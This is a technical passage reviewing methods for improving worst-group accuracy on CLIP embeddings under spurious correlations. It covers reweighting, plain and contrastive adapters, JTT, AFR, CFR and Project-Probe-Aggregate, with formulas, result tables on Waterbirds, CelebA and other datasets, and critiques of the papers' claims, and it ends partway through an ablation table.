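Discarding images wastes data. An alternative is to keep them all and give the rare ones more weight. If one class has four times as many images as the other, each image of the rare class usually gets a weight of 4. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) show in *Thumb on the Scale* that this weight is too small when data are scarce.

Their model has two classes whose features form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, and a linear classifier that minimises the weighted squared error. Let n₊ be the number of images in the rare class and r the ratio of the common class to the rare one. Their formula for the weight that makes the two error rates equal can be written as

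$$\rho = r + (r-1)\,\frac{d}{2n_+-d}, \qquad n_+ > \frac{d}{2}.$$

With unlimited data, the second term vanishes and the usual ratio is right. With 200 rare images, 800 common ones and 200 dimensions, the best weight is 7 instead of 4. The rare class needs this extra weight because an image with a large weight pulls the classifier towards itself, which reduces its own training error more than the error on new images of its class. Training with the usual ratio therefore still leaves the rare class at a disadvantage.

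In the same example, if the centres of the two clouds are four standard deviations apart, the formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% after discarding 600 common images. In general, using the best weight helps at most as much as doubling the number of images left after discarding, and this gain requires knowing the best weight.

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on real images by fine-tuning a ResNet-34 to detect straight hair in CelebA and refitting its last layer on small samples. About three directions in the features carried 99% of the variance, so they set d to 3. With 20 images, the formula raises the weight from 3.8 to 5.3, which clearly improved worst-class accuracy. With 1,000 images, the correction almost disappears, but the usual ratio still wasn't the best weight, so the theoretical model is incomplete.

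Applying the formula to CLIP takes some care, because the formula covers two classes, not four groups, and the right value of d is unclear. The effective dimension of CLIP's embeddings is probably much higher than three, because they describe the whole picture, whereas a network fine-tuned for one task can concentrate its features in a few directions. Setting d to 1,024, the full size of ResNet-50's embedding, would require more than 512 images in the rare class. CelebA's training set has more blond men than that, but Waterbirds has far fewer waterbirds on land.

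Below that limit, no weight, however large, makes the two error rates equal in this model. Discarding images still makes them equal, but with a higher error for both classes. Losses that require a larger margin for the rare class also work. The group-size correction of Zhu and colleagues is closer to these losses than to weighting, because it shifts the scores during training and leaves every image's weight at one.

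## Plain and contrastive adapters

An adapter transforms CLIP's image embeddings, whereas last-layer retraining leaves them unchanged and fits a new linear classifier to them. Plain adapters, which use ordinary training, improve worst-group accuracy on many datasets but do poorly on CelebA. Contrastive adapters do much better than plain ones on CelebA and Waterbirds, but worse on datasets without a spurious attribute.

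### Plain adapters

A plain adapter is a two-layer network f trained by ERM. For an image embedding u, write f̂(u) for the network's output scaled to length one, v_c for the embedding of class c, and y for the correct class. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\ell_{\text{ce}}(u) = -\log\frac{\exp\left(\hat f(u)^\top v_y/\tau\right)}{\sum_c \exp\left(\hat f(u)^\top v_c/\tau\right)}$$

with τ = 0.01. The adapter of Zhang and Ré starts from random weights, so it doesn't begin as the zero-shot classifier. They tried adding the original embedding back to the output, which would have kept the two closer, but it didn't help.

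Their worst-group accuracies with ResNet-50 are:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Nearest training image | Plain adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.6% | 7.9% | 39.9% | 60.8% |
| CelebA | 74.0% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 36.1% |
| Living-17 | 6.0% | 53.3% | 64.0% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 39.1% | 51.3% | 51.5% | 68.8% |

The plain adapter beat the probe on all four datasets and on the three other image datasets tested. The advantage was smaller with ViT-L/14. The adapter scored 78.4% on Waterbirds and 36.7% on CelebA, 8 to 13 points above the probe, but was about a point below it on Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02.

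Some of the adapter's advantage over the linear probe with ResNet-50 probably comes from easier training rather than the extra layer. Zhang and Ré list the same learning rate, momentum and batch size for both methods, but dividing the adapter's scores by the temperature of 0.01 multiplies its gradients by a hundred. Larger gradients would help a lot if the probe, which got 7.9%, had too little training. Zhu and colleagues got 61.4% on Waterbirds with a plain adapter, no better than with learned prompts. Learned prompts also divide the scores by the temperature, but they produce a linear classifier.

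The two papers disagree about whether a plain adapter helps on CelebA. Zhang and Ré's was 38 points worse than zero-shot, while Zhu and colleagues' was 6 points better, though the zero-shot score it beat, 55.0%, came from a poor prompt. Zhu and colleagues' adapter scored 60.6% with ResNet-50, which corresponds to 109 of the 180 blond men in the test set, compared with about 65 for Zhang and Ré's. Blond men are so rare that this gap barely affects the averages, 94.2% and 94.4%. Zhu and colleagues also adapt the class embeddings and trained for 100 epochs instead of at most 50, and either difference could have helped.

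Training settings can determine whether an adapter learns anything. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) compares optimisers when each class has only a few training images. Averaged over eleven datasets, zero-shot CLIP scored 60.2%, and so did adapters trained with SGD, the plain form of gradient descent. Adapters trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, reached 61.1% and 62.7% in two of these few-image settings. Long, Ajanthan and Hengel (2023) point out in *Modality-Aware Adaptation of Contrastive Language-Image Models* that all the recent lightweight adapters need tuning for each new task.

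### Looking up the nearest training image

Tip-Adapter requires no training. It stores the embeddings of the training images and compares each new image with them. Zhang and Ré tested a simple version that gives each test image the class of the most similar training image. The results are in the fourth column of the table above.

The lookup works well on Living-17, where the image most similar to a gibbon is probably another gibbon. It fails on CelebA, probably because an embedding describes the whole portrait. The portraits most similar to one of a blond man are likely to show other men, few of whom are blond. The lookup therefore repeats the imbalance of the training data, much as an ordinary probe does.

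### Why cross-entropy can leave groups apart

Zhang and Ré attribute poor worst-group accuracy to distances between embeddings. The encoder places images of the same class but different groups far apart, and cross-entropy may not bring them closer because it compares each image only with the class embeddings.

If a waterbird image's embedding has a cosine similarity with "waterbird" that is 0.05 higher than with "landbird", its loss at τ = 0.01 is log(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.007, so training hardly moves it further. Two images can also both be close to the class embedding but far from each other. If both have a cosine of 0.6 with the class embedding, their cosine with each other can be anything from −0.28 to 1.

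Zhang and Ré tested the diagnosis by measuring the average similarity between groups of the same class for several CLIP encoders, before and after adapter training. Higher similarity correlated with higher worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, where plain adapters did badly, training did not bring the groups closer together.

This correlation doesn't show that distance causes the errors. A blond man's embedding only has to be on the correct side of the class boundary, and it can be there while still far from the embeddings of blond women. Dai and Joshi reached about 90% on CelebA with last-layer retraining, which leaves every embedding unchanged. Bringing groups closer together can get them classified correctly, but it isn't necessary.

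### How contrastive training works

The method builds on earlier work that Michael Zhang and Christopher Ré did with others. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-n-Contrast*, first train a network by ERM and use its predictions as a guide to the spurious attribute. They then train a second network to give similar features to images with the same class but different predictions, and different features to images with different classes but the same prediction. Contrastive adapters apply this idea to frozen embeddings:

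1. Compute the embedding of every training image, and make an initial guess at its class.
2. Pick an image with a wrong guess. This is the anchor.
3. Draw images of the anchor's class with correct guesses at random. These are the positives.
4. Find the images of other classes whose original embeddings are most similar to the anchor's, and draw the negatives from them.
5. Update the adapter with a contrastive loss that pulls the anchor towards the positives and away from the negatives.
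6. Update it again with cross-entropy, on data in which each class has as many images with wrong guesses as with correct ones. Repeat from step 2.

Wrong guesses are meant to identify images from the minority groups. On Waterbirds, for example, the anchor might be a duck in a forest, the positives ducks on lakes, and the negatives landbirds in similar forests. Step 6 repeats the images with wrong guesses because ordinary cross-entropy would otherwise mostly fit the other images and could undo step 5.

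Write s_p for the cosine between the adapted embeddings of the anchor and positive p, and s_m for the same with negative m. With P positives, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\log\frac{e^{s_p/0.1}}{e^{s_p/0.1}+\sum_{m} e^{s_m/0.1}} .$$

Here is one anchor, a waterbird on land, with invented similarities:

| Image | Role | Cosine with anchor, before | Cosine with anchor, after |
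|---|---|---|---|
| First waterbird on water | positive | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Second waterbird on water | positive | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| First landbird on land | negative | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Second landbird on land | negative | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Before training, the first positive contributes e⁶ = 403 and the two negatives contribute e⁸ + e⁷ = 4,078. The fraction is 403/4,481, or 9.0%, and its negative logarithm is 2.41. For the second positive, the fraction is 3.5% and its negative logarithm is 3.35. The loss is the mean of the two logarithm values, 2.88. After training, both fractions are 93.6% and the loss is 0.07. The loss also pushes harder on negatives closer to the anchor, so the push on the first landbird is e¹ = 2.7 times as strong as the push on the second.

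For Waterbirds, CelebA and Living-17, Zhang and Ré list 2,048 positives and 2,048 negatives per anchor, with the negatives drawn from the 4,096 most similar images of other classes. On Waterbirds, step 4 doesn't narrow the choice of negatives, because the training set has only 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so the nearest 4,096 always include every image of the other class. Choosing similar negatives therefore can't explain the gains on Waterbirds, although the loss still gives more weight to the closest ones. Large numbers of positives and negatives aren't essential either, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA was still well above zero-shot with one of each per anchor.

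### Clusters in place of zero-shot predictions

Zhang and Ré describe the initial guesses as zero-shot predictions, but according to their appendix, the guesses for Waterbirds and CelebA came from clustering. They mapped the embeddings with UMAP, a technique meant to keep similar points close together, then used K-means to divide the images into as many clusters as there are classes. They used each image's cluster as its predicted class. They tried both kinds of guess and kept the one with the higher worst-group validation accuracy, a choice that requires group labels.

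Two clusters of Waterbirds images could easily separate water backgrounds from land backgrounds instead of waterbirds from landbirds. This would suit the method well, since every bird on the unusual background would become an anchor. Zero-shot errors are a poorer guide to the worst group. When Zhu and colleagues checked them with ResNet-50, only 15.6% of the misclassified images belonged to that group.

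The clusters also affect the comparison with DFR, since Zhang and Ré used the same guessed groups to balance its training data. DFR's low scores on Waterbirds therefore can't be due to zero-shot errors. Either the clusters matched the true groups badly, or the linear classifiers had too little training, as the ordinary ResNet-50 probe did.

### Must a positive have the anchor's class?

The paper defines positives inconsistently. In the main text, they are images of the anchor's class. The algorithm listing in the appendix requires only that the guess for the positive be correct and differ from the guess for the anchor.

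With two classes, these conditions ensure that a positive has the same class as its anchor. If the anchor is a waterbird, it was misclassified as a landbird. A positive must have a different prediction, "waterbird", and that prediction must be correct, so the positive is also a waterbird.

With 17 classes, the listing's conditions don't ensure that positives share the anchor's class. Suppose the anchor is an ape that the model guesses is a "bear". The listing allows any image with a correct guess other than "bear", so positives could come from 16 classes, only one of which is apes. If these classes supply similar numbers of correct guesses, about 94% of the positives would be the wrong animal, and the loss would pull apes towards them.

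The listing almost certainly omits the condition that positives must share the anchor's class. *Correct-n-Contrast* states this condition. The listing for the cross-entropy step also omits the class condition, although that step makes no sense without it. The results also suggest that positives shared the anchor's class. On Living-17, adding the contrastive loss to the resampled cross-entropy raised worst-group accuracy from 58.7% to 62.0%. That gain is within the variation between runs, but without the condition, training would have pulled apes towards 15 other kinds of animal, which should have clearly lowered accuracy.

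### Gains on two datasets, losses on five

Zhang and Ré emphasise the comparison with zero-shot classification, which is an easier baseline to beat than plain adapters. Contrastive adapters improved worst-group accuracy over zero-shot by 8.5 to 56.0 points on all nine of their datasets, two of which were text datasets.

| Dataset and encoder | Worst group, plain | Worst group, contrastive | Average, plain | Average, contrastive |
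|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 60.8% | 83.7% | 96.0% | 89.4% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 78.4% | 86.9% | 97.8% | 96.2% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 36.1% | 90.0% | 94.2% | 90.7% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 36.7% | 84.6% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| Living-17, ResNet-50 | 70.7% | 62.0% | 94.0% | 90.9% |
| Living-17, ViT-L/14 | 82.7% | 80.0% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10.02, ResNet-50 | 68.8% | 60.7% | 86.0% | 80.9% |
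| CIFAR-10.02, ViT-L/14 | 87.0% | 82.2% | 96.9% | 96.1% |

Contrastive training improved worst-group accuracy considerably on Waterbirds and CelebA and lowered it on the other two. The plain adapter also did better on the remaining three image datasets, tested with ResNet-50, by 2 to 9 points. So the contrastive adapter did better only on the two image datasets with a spurious attribute. Zhang and Ré acknowledge this, and say that plain adapters work better when groups are balanced. As with linear probes, balance can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10.02 has rare groups too. None of the five datasets where the plain adapter did better has an attribute that clearly misleads the classifier about the class.

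The gains on Waterbirds hold for other encoders. Worst-group accuracy was between 80.7% and 83.1% with CLIP's ResNet-101, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. With two encoders from CLOOB, a related image-text model, it was 83.0% and 85.8%.

With either encoder, the better version of DFR with the same guessed groups was within 1 point of the contrastive adapter on CelebA, but the contrastive adapter beat DFR by about 20 points on Waterbirds.

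Contrastive adapters also compare well with methods that train a whole ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights. The best of these in Zhang and Ré's comparison, SSA (Spread Spurious Attribute), scored 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA. SSA uses a small set of group labels to predict the rest, then applies Group DRO.

### Which part produces the gain

The conference version of Zhang and Ré's paper separates the contrastive loss from what they call hard sampling, which uses the initial guesses to choose images. Without the contrastive loss, hard sampling amounts to the resampled cross-entropy of step 6. The table gives worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 and the standard deviation across runs.

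| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (plain adapter) | 60.8 ± 0.9% | 36.1 ± 1.4% | 70.7 ± 0.9% | 68.8 ± 0.5% |
| Hard sampling only | 56.3 ± 1.5% | 84.5 ± 3.2% | 58.7 ± 4.9% | 58.5 ± 2.0% |
| Contrastive loss only | 75.2 ± 1.0% | 51.4 ± 5.9% | 67.4 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 1.2% |
| Both | 83.7 ± 0.7% | 90.0 ± 0.4% | 62.0 ± 1.6% | 60.7 ± 1.7% |

The two datasets that benefit, CelebA and Waterbirds, do so for different reasons. On CelebA, hard sampling alone provides 48 of the 54 points, so most of the gain comes from showing the rare images more often, as in the balanced probes. On Waterbirds, hard sampling alone makes the adapter slightly worse, while the contrastive loss alone adds 14 points, so most of the gain comes from pulling images together.

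Hard sampling also causes most of the drop in accuracy on Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02. On its own, it lowers accuracy by 10 to 12 points, whereas the contrastive loss lowers it by 2 to 3. On these datasets, initial guesses are wrong for reasons such as blur or an unusual pose, rather than a misleading cue that needs correcting. These wrongly guessed images make up half of the cross-entropy data.

Cross-entropy is necessary too. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 60.7% with ResNet-50, 37.8% with ResNet-101 and 23.1% with ViT-B/32, and varied by 8 to 12 points between runs. This is because the contrastive loss contains only cosines between images, so rotating all of the adapter's outputs together doesn't change it. The loss can gather the waterbirds in one place and the landbirds in another, but it doesn't move the waterbirds toward the text embedding of "waterbird".

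This makes two other results of the same test surprising. Without cross-entropy, ViT-B/16 still scored 77.7% and ViT-L/14 scored 82.4%, with little variation. Reversing the sign of all the adapter's outputs leaves the contrastive loss unchanged but swaps the two predicted classes. If the random starting weights are as likely to have one sign as the other, about half the runs should get the classes the wrong way round. The chance that all six runs, three per encoder, get them right would be 1 in 64. Some information about the class embeddings may therefore have entered these runs in another way.

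### Training on 100 images

Zhang and Ré also trained on small samples of Waterbirds that kept the original group proportions. With 100 images, only one of which showed a waterbird on land, the contrastive adapter's worst-group accuracy was still 20.8 points above zero-shot and 42.6 points above that of a ResNet-50 trained with SSA. With 250 images, its lead over SSA was 25.9 points.

The other reported differences imply that SSA was 21.8 points below zero-shot at 100 images, but the paper puts it at 17.6 below. A bigger limitation is that SSA had to train an entire network on those 100 images, while the adapter started from CLIP's embeddings and had far fewer weights to fit. The test shows that frozen CLIP embeddings help when data are scarce. A plain adapter or a probe trained on the same images would show how much of the advantage is due to contrastive training.

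The method also relies on validation images with group labels to choose its settings. The full Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 such images. If Zhang and Ré used all of them to choose settings for the adapter trained on 100 images, they used far more labelled data for selection than for training.

### The alignment bound and its limits

The theoretical argument for bringing groups together comes from *Correct-n-Contrast*. Its alignment loss for two groups of the same class is the average distance between the features of an image from one group and those of an image from the other. Let A_y be the largest alignment loss between any two groups of class y, k the number of groups in the class, and n_g the number of training images in group g. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

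$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(y)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(y)\ \le\ B\,C_1 A_y+\max_{g} C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_g}} .$$

The left side is the gap between the worst-group loss and the average loss within class y. B limits the size of the final layer's weights, C₁ measures how quickly the loss can change with the scores, and C₂ is the largest possible loss. If two groups have nearly the same features, a linear layer with moderate weights must give them nearly the same scores, so their losses can't differ much. The last term allows for the distances being computed from a small number of images.

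The bound limits the gap but not the error. A classifier that labels everyone "not blond" has no gap between men and women in either class, but it misclassifies every blond person. The features could also collapse to a single point, which would make the alignment loss zero and the classifier useless. Training therefore also has to keep the classes apart and the average loss low.

On Waterbirds, the bound rules out very little, even if the two groups of waterbirds have identical features. With δ = 0.05 and 56 waterbirds on land, its last term is 0.73 C₂, and no gap can exceed C₂ anyway. With CelebA's 1,387 blond men, the term falls to 0.15 C₂.

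The first term is even looser for CLIP adapters. The class embeddings serve as the final layer, and dividing by the temperature of 0.01 makes B at least 100. C₁ is about 1.4 for cross-entropy. An average distance of 0.1 between two groups would therefore allow a loss gap of 14, whereas random guessing between two classes gives a loss of only 0.69. Zhang and Ré argue that small adapters should generalise better under this theory because they can't stretch distances as much as large networks. They estimate that one of their adapters stretches distances by a factor of at most 29.3. This is a reason to prefer small networks, but the bound is still too loose to be a useful guarantee.

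The better support comes from experiments in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks to recognise coloured digits and varied how reliably the colour matched the digit. As the match became more reliable, worst-group accuracy fell and the alignment loss rose. JTT, which gives more weight to misclassified images, improved worst-group accuracy while keeping the features more informative about the digit than about the colour. These results show that alignment and accuracy tend to change together, but not that raising one raises the other.

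### Later tests and successors

Later comparisons often repeat the original scores. In Zhu and colleagues' tables, the contrastive adapter's results on Waterbirds, CelebA and Living-17 match those of Zhang and Ré to the decimal. Their MetaShift results are new and contradict the claim of consistent gains over zero-shot. With ResNet-50, the contrastive adapter scored 77.9%, compared with 86.2% for zero-shot and 84.6% for a plain adapter. With ViT-L/14, it scored 91.3%, compared with 93.2% for zero-shot. MetaShift's spurious correlation is mild and the zero-shot classifier already does well, so the method has little to correct.

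Zhu and colleagues also trained adapters to predict guessed groups instead of classes, with a correction for group size and no contrastive loss. With ResNet-50, these scored 78.2% on Waterbirds, 91.5% on CelebA and 87.7% on MetaShift. A linear probe trained the same way did better on Waterbirds (84.3%) and MetaShift (90.8%), and about as well on CelebA (91.1%). A linear classifier on unchanged embeddings can therefore reach the contrastive adapter's scores on Waterbirds and CelebA. Zhang and Ré thought their adapter's advantage over the nearest-image lookup was a sign that a nonlinear transformation may help, but the probe's results suggest that it isn't needed.

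Other contrastive methods do about as well with a large encoder but not with a small one. Zhu and colleagues list results for *Correct-n-Contrast* with a frozen encoder and for You and colleagues' method, which trains CLIP's final projection to bring images close to the centre of their class.

| Worst-group accuracy | *Correct-n-Contrast* | You and colleagues | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
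| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 61.2% | 76.9% | 83.7% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 84.5% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 63.9% | 73.7% | 90.0% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 79.2% | 84.8% | 84.6% |

*Correct-n-Contrast* had reached 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA when used to train a whole ResNet-50. Freezing CLIP's ResNet-50 appears to remove much of the method's benefit, though the two encoders were also pretrained differently.

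Kim, Oh and Kwak (2025), in *GroupCoOp*, object to transforming image features. They argue that a transformation is hard to learn for groups with few training images, so such methods often do worse than ordinary lightweight training. They train a separate text prompt for each group instead. Contrastive adapters did worse than plain ones on five datasets, which fits their claim, but the explanation about small groups fits the results less well. Contrastive training helped on Waterbirds, whose smallest group has 56 images, and hurt accuracy on CIFAR-10.02, whose smallest has 431. It also improved on zero-shot in the test with a single waterbird on land.

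If every training bird appeared on its usual background, guesses based on the background would all be correct, and the method would have no anchors. Zaazou and Thomas address this case by making the representation itself insensitive to backgrounds. Using a version of CLIP with a ConvNeXt image encoder, they report nearly the same accuracy on Waterbirds whether 95% or 100% of the training birds are on the matching background.

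## Guessing the groups when none are labelled

Contrastive adapters look for minority images among those that an initial classifier gets wrong. Several other methods also train a classifier that relies on the spurious attribute, treat its errors as the minority, and then train a corrected classifier. On CLIP's ResNet-50 embeddings, the older methods give modest results, but a newer one comes within 3 points of its own result with true group labels.

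### JTT and its error set

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), the simplest version, trains two networks in turn. It repeats the images that the first network misclassifies (the error set) many times in the second network's training data. It stops training the first network early, because a network that fits every training image would leave the error set empty. With ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA.

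A simple model gives an idea of how many errors should come from the minority. Suppose the background matches the bird in a share ρ of images, and the first classifier follows the background in all but a share ε of cases. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, show that minority images then make up

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

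of the errors. With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%. JTT's actual error set on Waterbirds was less pure. The figures that Liu and colleagues give for each group imply roughly these counts, and the last column shows the training data if each error appeared 20 times:

| Group | Training images | In the error set | With 20 copies of each error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,574 |
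| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 1,495 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 987 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 3,641 |

About 46% of the errors are minority images, and more than half are ordinary waterbirds on water, which the classifier misses because waterbirds are the rarer class.

These "wrong" finds are useful because they balance the classes. The last column has 5,069 landbirds and 4,628 waterbirds, and the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds on land backgrounds falls from 62 to 1 to less than 4 to 1. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy dropped to 80.7%. Swapping every image in the error set for a random one from the same group hardly changed accuracy (86.0%), so the benefit depends on how many images of each group the error set contains, not which ones.

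JTT still needs group labels for validation. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than that of ERM tuned for the worst group. Group labels for a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, about 120 images, were enough to choose good settings.

### AFR

AFR (automatic feature reweighting) replaces the error set with gradual weights and retrains only the last layer. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80% of the training images. Each remaining image i gets the weight

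$$\mu_i \propto \frac{e^{-\gamma p_i}}{n_{y_i}},$$

where p_i is the probability the network gives to the correct class and n_y is the number of held-out images in class y. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.05 gets 37 times the weight of an image of the same class with p = 0.95. AFR then refits the last layer with these weights and a penalty for moving far from the old layer. With ImageNet networks it scored 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA.

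The score on CelebA is lower because blond women, like blond men, are hard for the first network to classify. The training data contain 16 times as many blond women as blond men, so the women receive most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the weighting that best balanced the groups, using only the first network's predictions and the class labels, but even this could not balance them. Retraining with weights based on the true groups reached 86%. An ordinary classifier's predictions evidently don't distinguish blond men well enough from blond women whose hair is hard to classify.

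### CFR and the results on CLIP features

You and colleagues tested JTT and AFR with CLIP when they introduced their own method, CFR (contrastive feature recalibration). CFR first trains CLIP's final projection by ERM and collects the images it misclassifies. It then applies the same kind of contrastive loss as the contrastive adapter, but also pulls each of these images towards the centre of its class, which training updates as

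$$c_y \leftarrow (1-m)\,c_y + m\,\bar f_y .$$

Here f̄_y is the average embedding of a random sample of correctly classified images from class y, and m sets how fast the centre moves. The centre changes more smoothly than the average of a fresh sample would. A second loss, over all training images, pulls embeddings of the same class together and reduces the risk of overfitting to a small error set.

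Their worst-group accuracies include CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays:

| Dataset and encoder | ERM | AFR | JTT | Contrastive adapter | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 45.6% | 48.4% | 61.7% | 69.9% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, ViT | 57.9% | 73.4% | 83.6% | 86.1% | 88.2% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 52.8% | 53.4% | 60.2% | 64.0% | 73.7% |
| CelebA, ViT | 23.3% | 70.0% | 75.6% | 76.1% | 84.8% |
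| MetaShift, ResNet-50 | 73.9% | 76.9% | 78.5% | 77.9% | 81.5% |
| MetaShift, ViT | 89.2% | 90.3% | 91.2% | 91.3% | 93.7% |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 18.5% | 45.2% | 45.9% | 42.8% | 54.4% |
| CheXpert, ViT | 14.1% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 49.6% | 64.1% |

AFR barely helps with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, the 20% of training images it holds out would include only about 11 waterbirds on land, which may be too few when the encoder hasn't adapted to the task. Zhu and colleagues list the same AFR and JTT scores, rounded, but next to an ERM probe that scored 7.9%, so AFR's gain on Waterbirds looks like 40 points instead of 3.

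CFR's lead over the contrastive adapter with ResNet-50 depends on which run of the adapter is used for comparison. Zhang and Ré reported worst-group accuracy of 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA for their adapter. CFR's average accuracy on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 was also much lower than ERM's, at 77.6% compared with 94.1%. On CelebA with the same encoder, CFR had lower worst-group accuracy than the training-free prompts of Chuang and colleagues (82.2%).

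On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, the class centre contributed 3.9 points and the loss over all images contributed 7.3. Choosing the most similar images of other classes as negatives was no better than choosing negatives at random.

### Project-Probe-Aggregate

Zhu and colleagues change both the way groups are guessed and the correction that follows. Their three-step method, Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), uses linear classifiers on frozen CLIP embeddings.

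**Project.** PPA removes the directions of the class embeddings from the image embeddings, the reverse of the projection by Chuang and colleagues, which removes the background from the class embeddings. A linear classifier then learns to predict the class from what is left, which is mostly the background if the projection works well. In the two-coordinate model of Waterbirds used earlier for linear probes, removing the class coordinate would leave only the background, and the classifier would get every minority image wrong. Real embeddings keep some information about the bird, because the projection removes only two of 1,024 dimensions.

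The biased classifier also corrects for class frequency, which is essential on CelebA. A classifier that used only a person's sex would always predict "not blond", so it would misclassify all blond people. With the correction, it would predict "blond" for women and "not blond" for men, because women make up 94% of blond people but only 52% of the others. It would then misclassify blond men and non-blond women, so its errors would separate all four groups.

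**Probe.** Each image's guessed group combines its class with whether the biased classifier got it right. Two classes therefore give four groups. A new linear probe on the original embeddings learns to predict the group ĝ. If h_g is its score for group g and β_g is the group's share of the training data, the loss is

$$-\ln\frac{\exp\left(h_{\hat g}+\tau\ln\beta_{\hat g}\right)}{\sum_g \exp\left(h_g+\tau\ln\beta_g\right)} .$$

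With τ = 1, this is balanced softmax applied to groups. If the guesses on Waterbirds were perfect, the corrections would be:

| Group | Share | ln β |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | −0.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | −3.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | −4.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | −1.5 |

The log sizes of the largest and smallest groups differ by ln(3,498/56), or about 4.1. The probe must therefore score "waterbird on land" 4.1 higher than "landbird on land" for the loss to treat the two as equally likely for an image. The correction applies only in training, so the higher score remains afterwards and cancels the 62-to-1 ratio of landbirds to waterbirds on land.

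The final weights for a class are the sum of the weights of its groups. The result is an ordinary linear classifier with one weight vector per class, so it can classify an image without information about its group.

### A gap in the optimality proof

Zhu and colleagues say that PPA minimises the balanced group error, which is the plain average of the error rates of all groups. Their derivation is right up to the last step. If h_g now stands for the score of a group classifier trained without the correction, the best prediction is the class y with the largest

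$$\sum_{g\in y}\frac{P(g\mid x)}{\beta_g}\ \propto\ \sum_{g\in y}\exp\left(h_g-\ln\beta_g\right).$$

PPA instead picks the class with the largest sum of the corrected scores themselves, h_g − ln β_g. The appendix replaces the exponential with the score, as if the two were proportional, and doesn't justify this step.

Adding scores amounts to multiplying the corrected probabilities, while the optimal rule adds them. The two can disagree, as in this invented example for a bird photographed on water:

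| | On water | On land | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.010 |
| Landbird | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.032 |

The optimal rule answers "waterbird". PPA's rule answers "landbird", because of two small probabilities for a background that the picture doesn't show.

The rules agree if the bird and the background provide separate evidence. Each corrected probability is then a product u_y·v_a, where u_y depends on the bird and v_a on the background. The sum for a class is u_y(v₁ + v₂) and the product is u_y²v₁v₂, so both favour the class with the larger u_y. This factorization may be a fair approximation for CLIP, since Zaazou and Thomas found that bird and background embeddings roughly add up. One could also apply the optimal rule directly by keeping all four weight vectors and adding the exponentials, which takes almost no extra computation, but Zhu and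 colleagues don't report trying this.

Even a complete proof would concern only the average over the guessed groups, so it would not guarantee the best worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, τ = 1.2 scored 84.3%, compared with 82.7% for the theoretical value of 1. Zhu and colleagues chose τ using validation images with group labels.

### How good are the guesses?

Zhu and colleagues checked the guesses for waterbirds on land with ResNet-50. Recall is the share of images in this group that were correctly identified, and precision is the share of images guessed to be in the group that really were. The last two columns give the approximate counts these figures imply.

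| Source of the guesses | Recall | Precision | Waterbirds on land found | False finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot errors (contrastive adapter) | 46.4% | 15.6% | 26 of 56 | 141 |
| ERM errors (JTT) | 78.6% | 24.1% | 44 of 56 | 139 |
| PPA | 80.4% | 44.3% | 45 of 56 | 57 |

The precision figures must cover only errors on waterbirds. If they covered all errors, the zero-shot classifier would have made 167 in 4,795 images, but its average accuracy of 92.4% implies about 360. Liu and colleagues calculated precision over all errors and got 19.1% for JTT. For waterbirds alone, it would be about 26%, close to the 24.1% here.

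PPA finds only one more waterbird on land than JTT does, but it wrongly picks out far fewer waterbirds on water. More than half of the birds it picks out are still wrong, but only 68 of the 1,113 waterbirds (6%) end up in the wrong group. This error rate seems tolerable. In a separate test, PPA's worst-group accuracy stayed high when fewer than 10% of the images received random group labels within their class.

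### What true labels would add

An ablation with ResNet-50 separates the effects of the better guesses and the correction for group size.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
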